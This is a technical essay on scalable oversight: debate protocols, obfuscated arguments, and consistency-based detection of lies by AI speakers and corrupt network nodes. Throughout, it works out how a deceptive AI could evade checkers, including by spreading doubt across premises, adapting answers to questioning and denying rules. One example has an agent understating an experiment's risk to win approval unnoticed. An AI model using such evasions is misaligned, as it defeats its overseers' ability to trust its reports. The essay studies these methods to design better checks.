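Often no one can check a premise directly, and the speaker has to break it down into simpler ones. This can go on for many levels, which can make a false premise very hard to find. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems, in which one debater defended a wrong answer. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal error but gave no sign of where it was. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, but could say only that each step had a small chance of containing the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

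They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. A standard test shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so at least one of the two statements is false. To know which, the honest debater would need to know roughly where the factors are. The dishonest debater doesn't know this either, and can keep splitting each range into smaller ones.

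Ordinary logic can spread a lie in the same way. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A with an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, because "A implies F" is false only when A is true. Splitting both assertions in a similar way gives four statements, and ten rounds of splitting give 1,024, still with exactly one false. A judge who examines one of these at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

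In the resulting tree of 2,047 statements, every statement follows from the two below it, so the false claim at the top forces just one false statement at each level. That makes 11 in all, or about 0.5% of the answers. Christiano's example of counting primes had the same structure, but a liar there could know where the error was. Here the debater sincerely thinks that each of the 1,024 final statements is 99.9% likely to be true. None of those statements is a lie under the MASK benchmark's definition, so a test of whether the debater believes them would find nothing wrong.

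A judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones may look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments. With less than half of each tree complete, they already had about 30 statements. The largest disagreement about any final statement was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. They concluded that a large argument deserves trust only if random checks could find a single flaw in it, or if it is robust enough that its conclusion could be false only if many of its answers were false.

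### Betting on where the flaw is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) change the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, assuming particular answers to the earlier ones. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it says is too high or too low, which the debate moves on to. Each round is scored by comparing the subclaims' probabilities with the probability the estimator gave the claim they support. The prover gains if the two disagree in the direction it predicted and loses if they disagree in the other. A human judges the last claim in the chain.

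Under these rules, an obfuscated argument gains the prover almost nothing. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can put the main claim near 0% and each subclaim at 90%. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten subclaims again, the error falls to 1 percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. Their proof constructs this estimator using the true answers at each step, so it doesn't give a practical way to find one.

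A dishonest estimator can also spread a lie over many premises, leaving an honest prover no large error to point to. Suppose a true conclusion needs all 20 of its premises, and the estimator gives each a 95% probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold. These estimates imply a 36% probability that all 20 hold. With 90 premises, the probability falls to 1%, so the estimator almost denies the true conclusion while being wrong by 0.05 about each premise.

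Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the honest prover's argument is stable. If every premise's probability changes by less than some small amount, the conclusion's probability must change by less than a fixed fraction of that amount. This means that no small group of premises in a question-relation graph can decide the conclusion. Li and colleagues note that the assumption is equivalent to a limit on ρ, so if a conclusion is false, a substantial share of its premises, by weight, must be false too.

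That share shrinks with every further level. Suppose each claim is true if a majority of its 99 subclaims are true, and the speaker affirms 66 of them. If the claim is false, so are at least 17 of the 66, or 26%, and the same applies to the subclaims of each of those 17. The share of affirmed statements at the bottom that are false is then at least 6.6% after two levels, 1.7% after three, and 0.11% after five, where it amounts to 1.4 million of 1.25 billion statements. An error bound of 1% would therefore rule out the lie only in arguments of up to three levels.

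A debate can go deeper because it follows one branch at a time. Choosing at random among the affirmed subclaims at each of the five levels leads to a false statement about once in 880 attempts. If each claim had needed all 66 subclaims, the rate could have been once in 1.25 billion attempts. Li and colleagues also prove that if ρ is at least a certain size at each of d levels, any checker that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d judgements.

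### What prover-estimator debate leaves open

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to construct stable arguments when many independent pieces of evidence bear on each question that a human must judge. A majority vote over the evidence replaces the single judgement, and the number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the number of levels. Only the honest prover needs stability, since the estimator can defeat a false argument without it. But with voting, safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

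Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol, praised the proofs but thought that they did not solve the examples from 2020. Stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one fragile step. For instance, a speaker may have to explain what a question means before presenting evidence, and a misreading there would invalidate everything that follows. Each such step adds 1 to ρ, like the key premise in the earlier example, so a single one is manageable if people can check it, but twenty add 20.

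The estimator may also need far more computing power than the prover. The proven limit on its size includes a factor of 2^(2q) for q subclaims, which is about a million when q is ten, and a stable argument usually needs many subclaims. The two sides must have similar knowledge too. When a reader asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the theory assumes both can draw on the same heuristics, as two copies of one model could. A stronger prover might make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The protocol is therefore better suited to flaws that neither side can locate than to lies that only one side understands.

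Experiments have barely begun to test this. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained provers and estimators with between one and eight billion parameters on questions about long texts. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the smallest prover, whose behaviour they tracked most closely, hardly changed. They attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how training works, but small models, shallow debates and noisy scoring could explain the result equally well. The study also did not test obfuscated arguments. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports more success with debate on maths problems. When models were trained directly on an AI judge's scores, their scores kept rising while their accuracy peaked and then fell, and debate reduced this problem.

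### Lies that fade

Any speaker who answers in probabilities can use the estimator's trick of doubting every premise a little. An elementary theorem, which Adams and Levine stated in a 1975 article, limits this trick. They define a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. Under the theorem, the uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose, yet the conclusion that they all lose is certainly false.

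To put a conclusion at 0%, a speaker must therefore express doubts about the premises of every derivation that add up to at least 1 per derivation. If six derivations share no premises, the total doubt must be at least 6, however long they are. When the doubt within a derivation is spread evenly, each premise needs a third if there are three premises, but only 0.05 if there are 20.

Probabilities also make the liar's planning easier. The three derivations from A and B, B and C, and C and A required two outright denials. The liar can instead express 50% doubt about each of A, B and C, which satisfies Adams and Levine's rule for each derivation and adds up to only 1.5. Once the derivations are listed, linear programming finds the smallest total doubt efficiently, even where finding a minimum hitting set would take too long. A checker that considers the three derivations together can still expose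 this story. If the conclusion is certainly false, at least two of the premises must be false, so the doubts should add up to at least 2.

A speaker can also spread a lie across two-way relations by answering with probabilities. Suppose 21 questions form a chain in which each answer should have the same probability as the next, and the checker knows that the answer at one end is no. A speaker who wants to say yes at the other end can give the probabilities 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. This leaves a gap of 0.05 on each of the 20 relations, and honest answers might easily disagree by that much. If the speaker had to answer yes or no, the lie would break at least one relation.

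The checker can square the gaps and add them up, which gives 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05 for this chain. No other choice of probabilities between the two ends gives a lower total. In any graph, the liar achieves the lowest total by making every answer, apart from the lie and the anchor, the average of the answers related to it. Voltages in an electrical network follow the same rule. If each relation is a one-ohm resistor, with the lie at one volt and the anchor at zero, the power that the network uses equals the total squared gap. Power is the voltage squared divided by the resistance, so

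least total squared gap = 1/R,

where R is the effective resistance between the lie and the anchor.

Resistances add up along a chain, while k equal chains side by side have 1/k of the resistance of one. So k separate chains of L relations each have a resistance of L/k, which makes the least total k/L. A liar does better when the chains are longer and there are fewer of them.

In an expander, the chains are short and numerous. The second eigenvalue λ₂ gives R ≤ 2/(d − λ₂), so in the random graph of degree 10 the total is at least about 2. The typical value is about 4.4, because nearly all the resistance is in the ten relations at the lie and the ten at the anchor. Each of those 20 relations has a gap of about 0.44. The answers in between are all close to 0.5, so the many relations among them have very small gaps.

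A liar may instead want to keep the largest single gap small. The best way is to lower the probability by an equal amount at each step from the lie to the anchor, which makes the largest gap one divided by the length of the shortest chain between them. The next table gives both measures for the four graphs from earlier sections. Depending on the graph, the anchor is on the opposite side of the ring, in the other cluster, or at a typical distance from the lie.

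| Graph | Steps to the anchor | Smallest possible largest gap | Least total squared gap | Fewest contradictions with yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 500 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2 |
| Wrapped grid | 16 | 0.06 | about 0.8 | 4 |
| Two clusters | 3 | 0.33 | about 4.9 | 5 |
| Random, degree 10 | 3 or 4 | 0.25 to 0.33 | about 4.4 | 10 |

Probabilities reduce the penalty for the lie by a factor of 500 on the ring, but by a factor of only a little over two in the random graph. Making the random graph larger has little effect. With a million questions, a typical anchor is about seven steps away, so at least one gap must still be 0.14 or more.

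Suppose that honest answers typically disagree by 0.05 across a relation. In the random graph, an honest speaker's squared gaps add up to about 12.5. If the disagreements are independent, this total varies by only about 0.25, so the 4.4 added by the lie is easy to detect. On the ring, the honest total is about 2.5 and varies by about 0.1, so the 0.004 added by the lie is too small to detect.

Small distortions add little to the total, even in an expander, because the total depends on the square of the change. Suppose a company stops any experiment with more than a 5% risk of damaging its systems, and the agent believes the risk is 8%. Reporting 4% instead adds about 0.007 to the total in the random graph, with no gap larger than 0.02. The agent gets its experiment approved, and the checker sees only gaps that honest disagreement would explain.

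## Can a liar who adapts its answers survive any short questioning?

The checking rates worked out earlier assume committed answers, which the speaker fixes before the checker chooses what to ask. In a conversation, a speaker can instead make up each answer after hearing the question, knowing all its earlier answers. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote sample dialogues to get GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to lie in this way. In one, the speaker says the capital of France is Madrid. When asked about famous attractions in the capital, it reasons privately that it has to stay consistent, and names the Prado Museum and the Royal Palace. It then denies that Montmartre is in the capital of France. In another dialogue, the question after the lie is about the capital of Germany. The speaker decides that this is unrelated to its lie and truthfully answers Berlin.

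GPT-3.5 was only partly good at adapting its answers to protect a lie. When Pacchiardi and colleagues followed its lies with questions such as "Are you sure about that?", it stood by them more than 80% of the time, but these questions tested only whether it would repeat itself. If the user told it that it could stop lying, it often contradicted its lie by giving the true answer to the original question, though it never admitted that it had lied. Suppose instead that a liar never forgets an answer and breaks a relation only when it has to.

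### Lying only when asked

Suppose again that every relation is two-way and every answer is yes or no. The liar answers question v falsely, and the checker asks a related question, then questions related to that one, and so on. The liar can answer all of them falsely, and no relation breaks until the checker reaches an anchor.

Suppose a random graph has a million questions, each related to 10 others, and the checker doesn't know where the only anchor is. After asking about v, the checker asks 100 more questions, each related to one already asked. The liar's 101 false answers then have about 810 relations to questions the checker hasn't asked, and the chance that one of these leads to the anchor is about 0.08%. If the liar had committed to lying only about v, the first related question would have exposed the lie.

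This weakens the earlier counting argument, which used a bound on the share of wrong answers to derive a guarantee about a single question. That argument assumes that the speaker answers every question in the graph, but a speaker who adapts has to tell covering lies only about the questions the checker asks. Even if a consistent lie about v needed 500,000 false answers, this liar would give only 101. If the system answers a million questions for all its users, that is about 0.01% of its answers, well within an error bound of 1%. The bound would rule out the lie only if it held within this one conversation, where every answer was false.

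Lying is harder if the checker jumps between distant questions. The liar may answer a distant question truthfully and then face a question that links that answer to the lie, so that either reply breaks a relation. Nearby anchors also help the checker. In another of Pacchiardi and colleagues' dialogues, the speaker says that 13 times 4 is 42, that 42 is a multiple of 13, and then that 42 divided by 13 is 4. The three answers agree with each other, but anyone can check them with simple arithmetic.

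### How long it takes to close a loop

When questions have more than two possible answers, a loop of relations can expose a lie without an anchor, as the triangle in the rota example did. But until the checker has asked every question in some loop, the questions asked so far and the relations between them form a tree. On a tree, the liar can give any false answer to the first question and work outwards without contradiction, because each later answer has to satisfy only one two-way relation, which fixes it.

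In a random graph of degree 10 with a million questions, only about one question in 2,700 belongs to a triangle, and the shortest loop through a typical question contains about seven questions. A liar can therefore usually answer five related questions about a lie without any risk from loops.

Loops can't be very long everywhere, however. Bandeira, Kunisky and colleagues (2026), in *The Hypergraph Moore Bound*, restate a theorem of Alon, Hoory and Linial: if a graph has n questions and an average degree d above 2, it contains a loop of at most

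2⌈log_(d−1) n⌉ + 2

relations. For a million questions and degree 10, this is 16. On the ring, whose degree is exactly 2, the only loop contains every question. As long as relations join pairs of questions, expansion thus helps short questioning as well, because it keeps the chains to anchors short. Relations among three or more questions can behave very differently.

### When every small group of answers fits together

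Suppose a hotel with 100 rooms bills 101 guests for single rooms on the same night. An investigator asks the manager which room each guest had. Whichever guests the investigator asks about first, the manager can name a different room for each of the first 100, so those answers will be consistent. The smallest contradictory set contains all 101 answers, even though anyone who counts the rooms can see that the bill is false.

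The same can happen when each relation involves only three questions. Suppose each relation requires either an odd or an even number of yeses among its three questions, and the number of relations is a fixed multiple of n, the number of questions. *Definable Inapproximability* (2018) proves that if the relations are suitably spread out, then for every group of up to αn relations, some set of answers satisfies the whole group, where α stays fixed as n grows.

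The proof relies on a form of expansion. In any group of relations of that size, at least one question belongs to only one relation in the group. We can set that relation aside, satisfy the others, and then choose the answer to that question so that the one we set aside holds too. We satisfy the others by repeating the same step until no relations remain.

The whole system can still be highly contradictory. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each relation requires an odd or an even number, and there are slightly more than 100 relations per question. Then in a large system, almost certainly no set of answers satisfies more than 60% of the relations.

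One lie can create this situation. Suppose all the relations depend on one key question. If its answer is no, each group of three answers must contain an even number of yeses. If its answer is yes, a randomly drawn list determines which groups must contain an odd number of yeses and which an even number. Suppose also that the true answers are all no, so the truth satisfies every relation. A liar who says yes to the key question then breaks at least 40% of the relations, however it answers the rest.

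If the liar has committed to all its answers, six random checks find a broken relation 95% of the time. If it adapts its answers, it can answer a number of questions proportional to n before any relation breaks, whatever the checker asks. *Definable Inapproximability* proves that it can continue forever if the checker never compares more than a fixed share of n answers at once. When relations joined pairs of questions, expansion meant that a small set of lies broke many relations. Here expansion helps the liar, because every small group of relations contains a question whose answer it can adjust to hide the lie.

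Small contradictions appear when there are many more relations. They come from even covers, which are sets of relations that together include each question an even number of times. If we add up the yeses in all the relations of an even cover, we count each question an even number of times, so the total is even. But if an odd number of those relations require an odd number of yeses, the total would have to be odd, so no answers can satisfy them all.

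Bandeira and colleagues prove that any set of on the order of n^1.5 relations, each among three of n questions, contains an even cover of at most a constant times log n relations. For a million questions, n^1.5 is a billion, or 1,000 relations per question. With fewer relations, each tenfold increase in their number lowers the theorem's upper bound on the size of the smallest even cover about a hundredfold. When each relation joins only two questions, a few relations per question are enough to guarantee a cover of about log n relations.

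### Fixed answers that still take long to check

A contradiction can be hard to find even when the liar has committed to every answer. In *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005) study a fixed list of n yes-or-no answers and a set of relations, each among at most three of them. The checker knows the relations and must accept any list that satisfies them all. It must reject any list that is far from consistent, meaning that at least a certain share of the answers would have to change to satisfy every relation.

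"Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test" proves that for some sets of relations among n answers, any reasonably reliable checker must read a fixed share of the answers, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. The number of relations in these sets is only proportional to n. Every list that breaks a relation contains three answers that prove the fault, but finding those three is difficult. When each relation involves only two answers, on the order of √n questions always suffice.

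The lists of answers that are hard to reject break exactly one of the basic relations, chosen at random, but differ from every consistent list in many places. A speaker who gave such a list would have told many lies but left only one contradiction. This can't happen in a graph with high edge expansion where each relation links two questions.

Expansion prevents a checker from testing many relations at once by adding them up. For example, if A, B and C must contain an even number of yeses, and so must C, D and E, then so must A, B, D and E, because C cancels. If a large sum involved only a few questions, asking those few would test every relation in it. But Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that, with expansion, any sum of more than a small share of the relations involves a fixed share of all the questions. Choosing questions adaptively doesn't help the checker either, because until it has the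 last answer in one of these relations, the other answers don't show whether the relation will hold.

The constants in the proof were not optimized, and the share of answers it requires a checker to read is below one in 10^26. The theorem therefore describes how the work grows in very large systems, but it can't be used to calculate how many of 1,000 questions a checker would have to ask. Locally testable codes avoid the difficulty because they are designed with many redundant relations.

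The relations need expansion for one lie to force many others, and they need small contradictory sets, such as triangles and short chains to anchors, for a few questions to expose it. A checker can add relations to create these sets without losing expansion, because adding relations to a graph never lowers its edge expansion. Adding anchors shortens the chains. If 100 of the 1,000 questions in the random graph of degree 10 are anchors, placed at random, about 65% of the others have a direct relation to an anchor, and nearly all the rest are two relations away. A liar who adapts then usually fails at once or after one more question.

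### Questioning an earlier copy

A checker can also take away the liar's freedom to adapt. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported that dishonest debaters in the physics debates described earlier often escaped by changing what they claimed to have meant. In one problem, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. A debater argues that the water spills over when the air escapes because the iceberg's displacement increases. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. The debater can use whichever meaning helps defend the step being questioned.

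Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination. The opponent questions copies of the debater taken just after it made the claim, before it knew which step the opponent would attack. If the copies consistently choose one meaning, the opponent attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If their answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the inconsistency. Nobody can copy a human debater, so they approximated this by going back to the original claim whenever an answer surprised the opponent, settling the answer, and replaying the debate from there.

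Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a related use of copies in 2025. In his protocol, one debater may overrule a small share of the human judge's answers, and a snapshot of that debater decides which ones. The snapshot resets after every question, so its decisions can't depend on what it has already overruled. They therefore form one fixed rule, and the checker can test on random questions whether it overrules too many answers. Irving's main worry is that the debater must work out a great deal before the snapshot is taken, which could be very hard.

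Anyone who can restart a language model from a saved conversation can use this method. Pacchiardi and colleagues did this, returning to the point just after the original lie for each follow-up question. Each copy of the model could fit its answer to the lie, but not to the other copies' answers, because those weren't in its context.

Suppose the investigator in the hotel example could question a fresh copy of the manager about each guest. If every copy picked a room at random, 20 answers would put two guests in the same room 87% of the time. But if the manager had prepared a list in which only two guests shared a room, 20 answers would include both of those guests only 4% of the time. Questioning copies is therefore much better at exposing improvised stories than planned ones. Copies of one model might also avoid a clash without any plan, because they could all work out the same list from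 the same starting point.

### Halving the distance to an anchor

If a chain of relations joins the lie to an anchor, a checker can find a broken relation quickly even when the liar adapts. Suppose a message reported that a safety test had failed, and 16 people in turn forwarded it unchanged. The checker has the last copy, which says "fail". An AI agent that handled all the messages claims that the original said "pass". Number the original 0 and the last copy 16. The checker starts with the middle of the chain and keeps the half whose ends disagree:

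| Message the checker asks about | Agent's answer | Messages between which a relation must break |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | pass | 8 and 16 |
| 12 | fail | 8 and 12 |
| 10 | pass | 10 and 12 |
| 11 | fail | 10 and 11 |

After four questions, the agent has said that message 10 reported a pass and that message 11, an unchanged copy of it, reported a failure. Different answers could have put the contradiction elsewhere in the chain, but four questions would still have found it. This is because, whatever the agent says about the middle message, its answers about the two ends of one half of the chain will disagree. A chain of L relations takes about log₂ L questions, so a chain of 1,000 takes ten.

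The checker has to know which questions make up the chain, their order, and the true answer at the anchor. Here, all the answers should be the same. If some relations required opposite answers, the checker would also need to know which ones to tell which half contained the break. To deduce what the original said from the last copy, the checker would have to confirm all 16 relations. After halving, it needs to confirm only one, in this case that someone forwarded message 10 unchanged.

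The method also works on a chain of implications from a statement the liar affirms to one the checker knows is false. Somewhere along the chain, the liar must affirm a premise and deny the conclusion next to it. The method works less well if the speaker answers in probabilities and spreads the lie evenly along the chain, because the gap the checker finds may be only 1/16.

### Asking about many answers at once

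If the checker may ask compound questions, the same halving can defeat liars who survive a long series of simple ones. *How To Lie Without Being (Easily) Convicted* (Pudlák and Buss, 1995) describes a game in which a liar claims to know a case where a logically necessary statement is false. The checker may pick any statement, however complex, and ask whether it holds in the liar's supposed case. The checker wins by pointing to a few answers that directly contradict each other. *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege Proofs via Pudlák-Buss Games* (Ben-Sasson and Harsha, 2010) compares the game to a criminal trial.

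The number of questions needed is proportional to the logarithm of the length of the shortest proof of the statement the liar denies. The questioner asks whether every step in the first half of a proof is true, then keeps halving the range to find a step where the liar accepts all the steps before it but rejects the set once it is included. That step is either an axiom or follows from a few earlier ones, so a fixed number of further questions produces the contradiction. For a proof with a million steps, the halving takes about 20 questions. The questioner needs to have the proof before the trial starts.

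In the hotel, the investigator can ask how many of the 101 guests stayed in rooms 1 to 50. Whatever number the manager gives, one half of the hotel has more guests than rooms. The investigator can narrow this down to a single room with at least two guests in seven such questions, whereas asking about guests one at a time could take 101.

Compound questions also expose the lie about the key question in the three-question system. For n = 1,000, a computer can quickly find a contradictory even cover with at most 1,001 relations. The checker puts these relations in order and asks whether the total number of yeses in the first half is odd or even, then asks the same about longer or shorter stretches. After about ten such questions isolate one relation, the checker asks its three questions individually. The liar's answers must then violate either that relation or the arithmetic connecting the totals.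 But each total may cover hundreds of answers, and the miscounting found in earlier experiments suggests that honest models would often get the totals wrong.

How long a liar can survive depends on which compound questions are allowed. Suppose the liar claims that n + 1 pigeons each have one of n holes to themselves. Ben-Sasson and Harsha give a new proof that if the questioner can combine statements with only a few alternating layers of "and" and "or", the liar can survive a number of questions that grows as a power of n. The liar assigns pigeons to holes a few at a time, only as each question requires. Counting can't be expressed efficiently in so few layers, so the questioner can't use it as a shortcut.

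Halving can also fail when answers are too large to give in full. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a debater lies about the result of a computation with an exponential number of steps. The opponent wants to compare the computer's state at the start, middle and end, and keep whichever half contains an error. If the debater can describe the middle state only roughly, many exact states will fit the description. Some follow from the start and others lead to the false result, but none does both, and the debater never has to say which it meant.

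Questioning an earlier copy solves this problem. The opponent can ask the copy for any single digit of any state, and the copy answers without being told which half the opponent is attacking. If the copy answers from exact states, the opponent can keep halving the computation until one wrong step remains. If it doesn't, repeated questions about the same digit will produce conflicting answers. In the formal model, this extends debate from problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory (the class PSPACE) to problems whose solutions may be exponentially long (NEXP). The opponent must still be able to tell which half is wrong, and obfuscated arguments are designed to prevent that.

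## What if the relations themselves come from the liar?

So far we have assumed that the checker knows the relations and the speaker can falsify only the answers. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky describes liars who falsify the relations instead. Someone who wants to convince a biologist that a designer made humans would have to lie about the retina, the structure of the brain, the weak bonds that hold proteins together and nearly everything else in the body. Most creationists avoid this by denying the theory of evolution, since without it those facts no longer count against a designer. To protect that denial, they misdescribe how science works, such as what scientists mean by "theory".

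The agent in the experiment example can do the same. With Bill as an anchor, its best story so far left one contradiction. Suppose it now claims that the machine's log sometimes misses a job and missed Tuesday's. It also lies about Run, Machine, File and Figures, and tells the truth about Log and Bill. The claim removes the relation between Machine and Log, and the one between Machine and Bill, because the provider works out its charge from the log. The story takes five false statements, leaves no contradictions and agrees with the invoice.

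### What it costs to deny a rule

We can add the rule to the graph as the question "Does the log record every job?" The rule is then a shared premise, like the clock that six machines had in common, and a false answer removes every relation that depends on it.

How much this helps a liar depends on how many different rules supply the question's relations. Suppose the 5,000 relations in the random graph of degree 10 come from 50 rules, with 100 relations assigned to each rule at random. The ten relations of a typical question then come from about nine different rules, so hiding a lie about it takes about nine false rules. If all ten came from the same rule, one false rule would be enough.

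A liar who denies a rule stands out when other people know the rule or can test it. The provider and its other customers may know whether the log misses jobs, even if they know nothing about Tuesday. Confirming 50 rules also takes far less work than confirming 5,000 relations. A checker can also test a rule against past records. If the log missed 1% of jobs, the chance that 300 earlier jobs all appeared in it would be only 5%.

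A liar can attract less attention by accepting the rule and claiming an exception. Yudkowsky imagines someone who believes there is a dragon in a garage and, when told that beliefs need evidence, replies that beliefs about dragons don't. Similarly, an agent can claim that the log missed Tuesday's job, and 300 logged jobs make this unlikely but don't contradict it. The checker can make such exceptions harder to invent by asking about the rules first, before the agent knows what other questions will follow. If the agent has already said that the log never misses a job, it has to contradict itself to use this excuse.

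### When the speaker supplies every relation

Some checkers can't tell on their own which answers are related. For example, Kassner and colleagues built their graphs from reasons given by the same model whose answers they wanted to correct.

Suppose a checker asks the speaker all 1,000 questions and also asks whether each of the random graph's 5,000 relations exists. A liar can answer one question falsely and deny that its ten relations exist. That takes 11 false statements out of 6,000, or 0.18%. When the checker knew the relations and tolerated no contradictions, the same lie required false answers to all 1,000 questions. Expansion no longer helps, because lying about a set S of questions now takes only |S| + |∂S| false statements, and in a random graph this total is smallest when S contains a single question.

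The checker can recover much of the lost protection by confirming a few relations independently. If it confirms the ten relations of an important question, the liar has to falsify all ten neighbouring answers and then deny about 90 relations further out. Including the original lie, that is about 101 false statements, or 1.7%, so an error bound of 1% covering answers and relations together would rule the lie out. The same precaution helps much less in the ring of 100 small clusters, because the liar can falsify all ten answers in a cluster and deny the two relations leading out of it, which is 12 false statements out of 5,600, or 0.21%.

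A speaker asked to list the relations can also leave some out, and an omission may not count as a false statement. The checker needs another source to find the missing relations.

### Networks whose members check each other

The closest theorems concern networks in which each member tests some of the others. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied how a computer could find its own faulty parts by having the parts test each other. A working part tests correctly, but a faulty one may report anything. Researchers call this the PMC model, after the authors' initials.

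*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2018) applies the same model to corruption. Each node is truthful or corrupt, and tells a central checker which of its neighbours are truthful and which are corrupt. Truthful nodes always report correctly. Corrupt nodes can coordinate, and may call each other truthful, call truthful neighbours corrupt, or report accurately on some neighbours to gain trust.

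The checker needs most of the nodes to be truthful. If half are corrupt, they can report each other as truthful and every other node as corrupt, and the checker can't tell which half is corrupt. As with the complete flip, it would need outside information.

The graph must also be a good expander, in a sense that counts neighbours instead of relations. For some δ below 1/8, a graph with n nodes is a δ-good expander if it meets two conditions:

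- Every set of at most 2δn nodes has more neighbours outside the set than it has members.
- At least one edge joins any set of at least δn nodes to any set of at least n/4 nodes.

Alon and colleagues prove that if most nodes in such a graph are truthful, the checker can correctly classify more than (1 − δ)n nodes, whatever the corrupt nodes report.

The proof is simple when truthful nodes have a clear majority. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 nodes are truthful and δ is 5%. The checker keeps only the edges whose two ends approve each other. Each remaining connected group then contains only truthful nodes or only corrupt ones, because a truthful node never approves a corrupt one. *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks* (Ahlswede and Aydinian, 2007) describes earlier uses of this fact in finding faulty processors.

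Truthful neighbours always approve each other, so no edge between them disappears. If the largest truthful group had fewer than 5,500 members, we could divide the truthful groups into two collections of at least 500 nodes each. The larger would have at least 3,000 nodes, which is more than n/4, so some edge would join the two collections. This is impossible because that edge would join truthful nodes in different groups.

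The checker therefore finds a group of at least 5,500 nodes that approve each other. Since fewer than half the nodes are corrupt, this group must be truthful, and its reports determine the type of every neighbour. The second condition guarantees an edge between the group and any set of 500 nodes, so fewer than 500 nodes can lack a neighbour in the group.

When truthful nodes have only a bare majority, the corrupt nodes can form a rival group of almost the same size. The theorem still holds, but Alon and colleagues prove that finding a truthful majority consistent with the reports is NP-hard.

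The theorem also requires each node to check many others. The final version of *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2020) includes a condition which implies that a random graph needs a degree of about 95 for δ to be as low as 1/8, and about 240 for δ to be as low as 5%. It also gives a bound that improves when few nodes are corrupt. In graphs with the best possible eigenvalues and a degree d of at least 100, the number of corrupt nodes the checker fails to classify is at most 32/d times the total number of corrupt nodes, and the same limit applies to truthful nodes. In such a graph with 100 corrupt nodes and a degree of 240, the checker fails to classify at most 13 corrupt nodes and 13 truthful ones.

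A checker that knows some node is truthful may not need a truthful majority. The final version shows that the nodes in the largest connected truthful group can classify most of the network by passing along their results, even when corrupt nodes outnumber truthful ones. At a degree of 400, for instance, 30% truthful nodes are enough to classify at least 90% of the network. If the checker can verify one member of the largest truthful group by hand, it can use that member to identify the others.

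### Finding every corrupt node

Classifying nearly all the nodes takes far fewer checks than finding every corrupt one. Preparata and colleagues prove that identifying all of up to t faulty units requires at least 2t + 1 units in total, and at least t others must test each unit. If fewer than t units test a particular unit, all of its testers could be faulty, and their reports could not establish whether that unit is faulty too.

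*Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) shows that these conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other. If up to 100 of 1,000 nodes may be corrupt, finding all the corrupt ones therefore takes at least 100,000 examinations. If every node in the random graph of degree 10 examines all its neighbours, there are only 10,000 examinations.

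### Networks in which nobody can prove they are truthful

Without expansion, a small minority of lying nodes can prevent the checker from identifying even one truthful node. Alon and colleagues prove this for any graph that can be split into pieces of at most εn nodes by removing at most εn nodes. The result holds even if the checker knows that at least (1 − 2ε)n nodes are truthful.

For example, suppose 1,000 nodes form a ring, and we remove 31 of them at roughly equal distances. This leaves 31 arcs of at most 32 nodes. The corrupt party takes the 31 removed nodes and all the nodes in one arc, at most 63 in total. The removed nodes denounce all their neighbours. The nodes in the corrupt arc behave like those in every other arc, approving each other and denouncing the removed nodes on either side. The checker can work out that the 31 removed nodes are corrupt, but any of the arcs could be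 the corrupt one.

This result concerns certainty. If each arc is equally likely to be corrupt, a node chosen from one arc still has about a 97% chance of being truthful. That might be enough for a routine task, but not when a single lie could do serious damage and the liar chose where to place it.

In *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*, Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2019) define a graph's critical number as the fewest corrupt nodes that can prevent the checker from identifying any truthful one. To estimate it, they take each set of nodes that could be removed from the graph and add the number removed to the size of the largest connected piece left. The critical number is at most the smallest such total and at least half of it.

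The next table applies these results to graphs with a million nodes. The grid figure comes from cutting the grid along diagonals. The random graph figure combines the lower limit from Jin and colleagues with an eigenvalue bound from Alon and colleagues.

| Graph | Corrupt nodes that can hide every truthful one | Share of all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1,999 are enough | 0.2% |
| Wrapped grid | about 23,600 are enough | 2.4% |
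| Random, degree 10 | at least about 53,000 | at least 5% |

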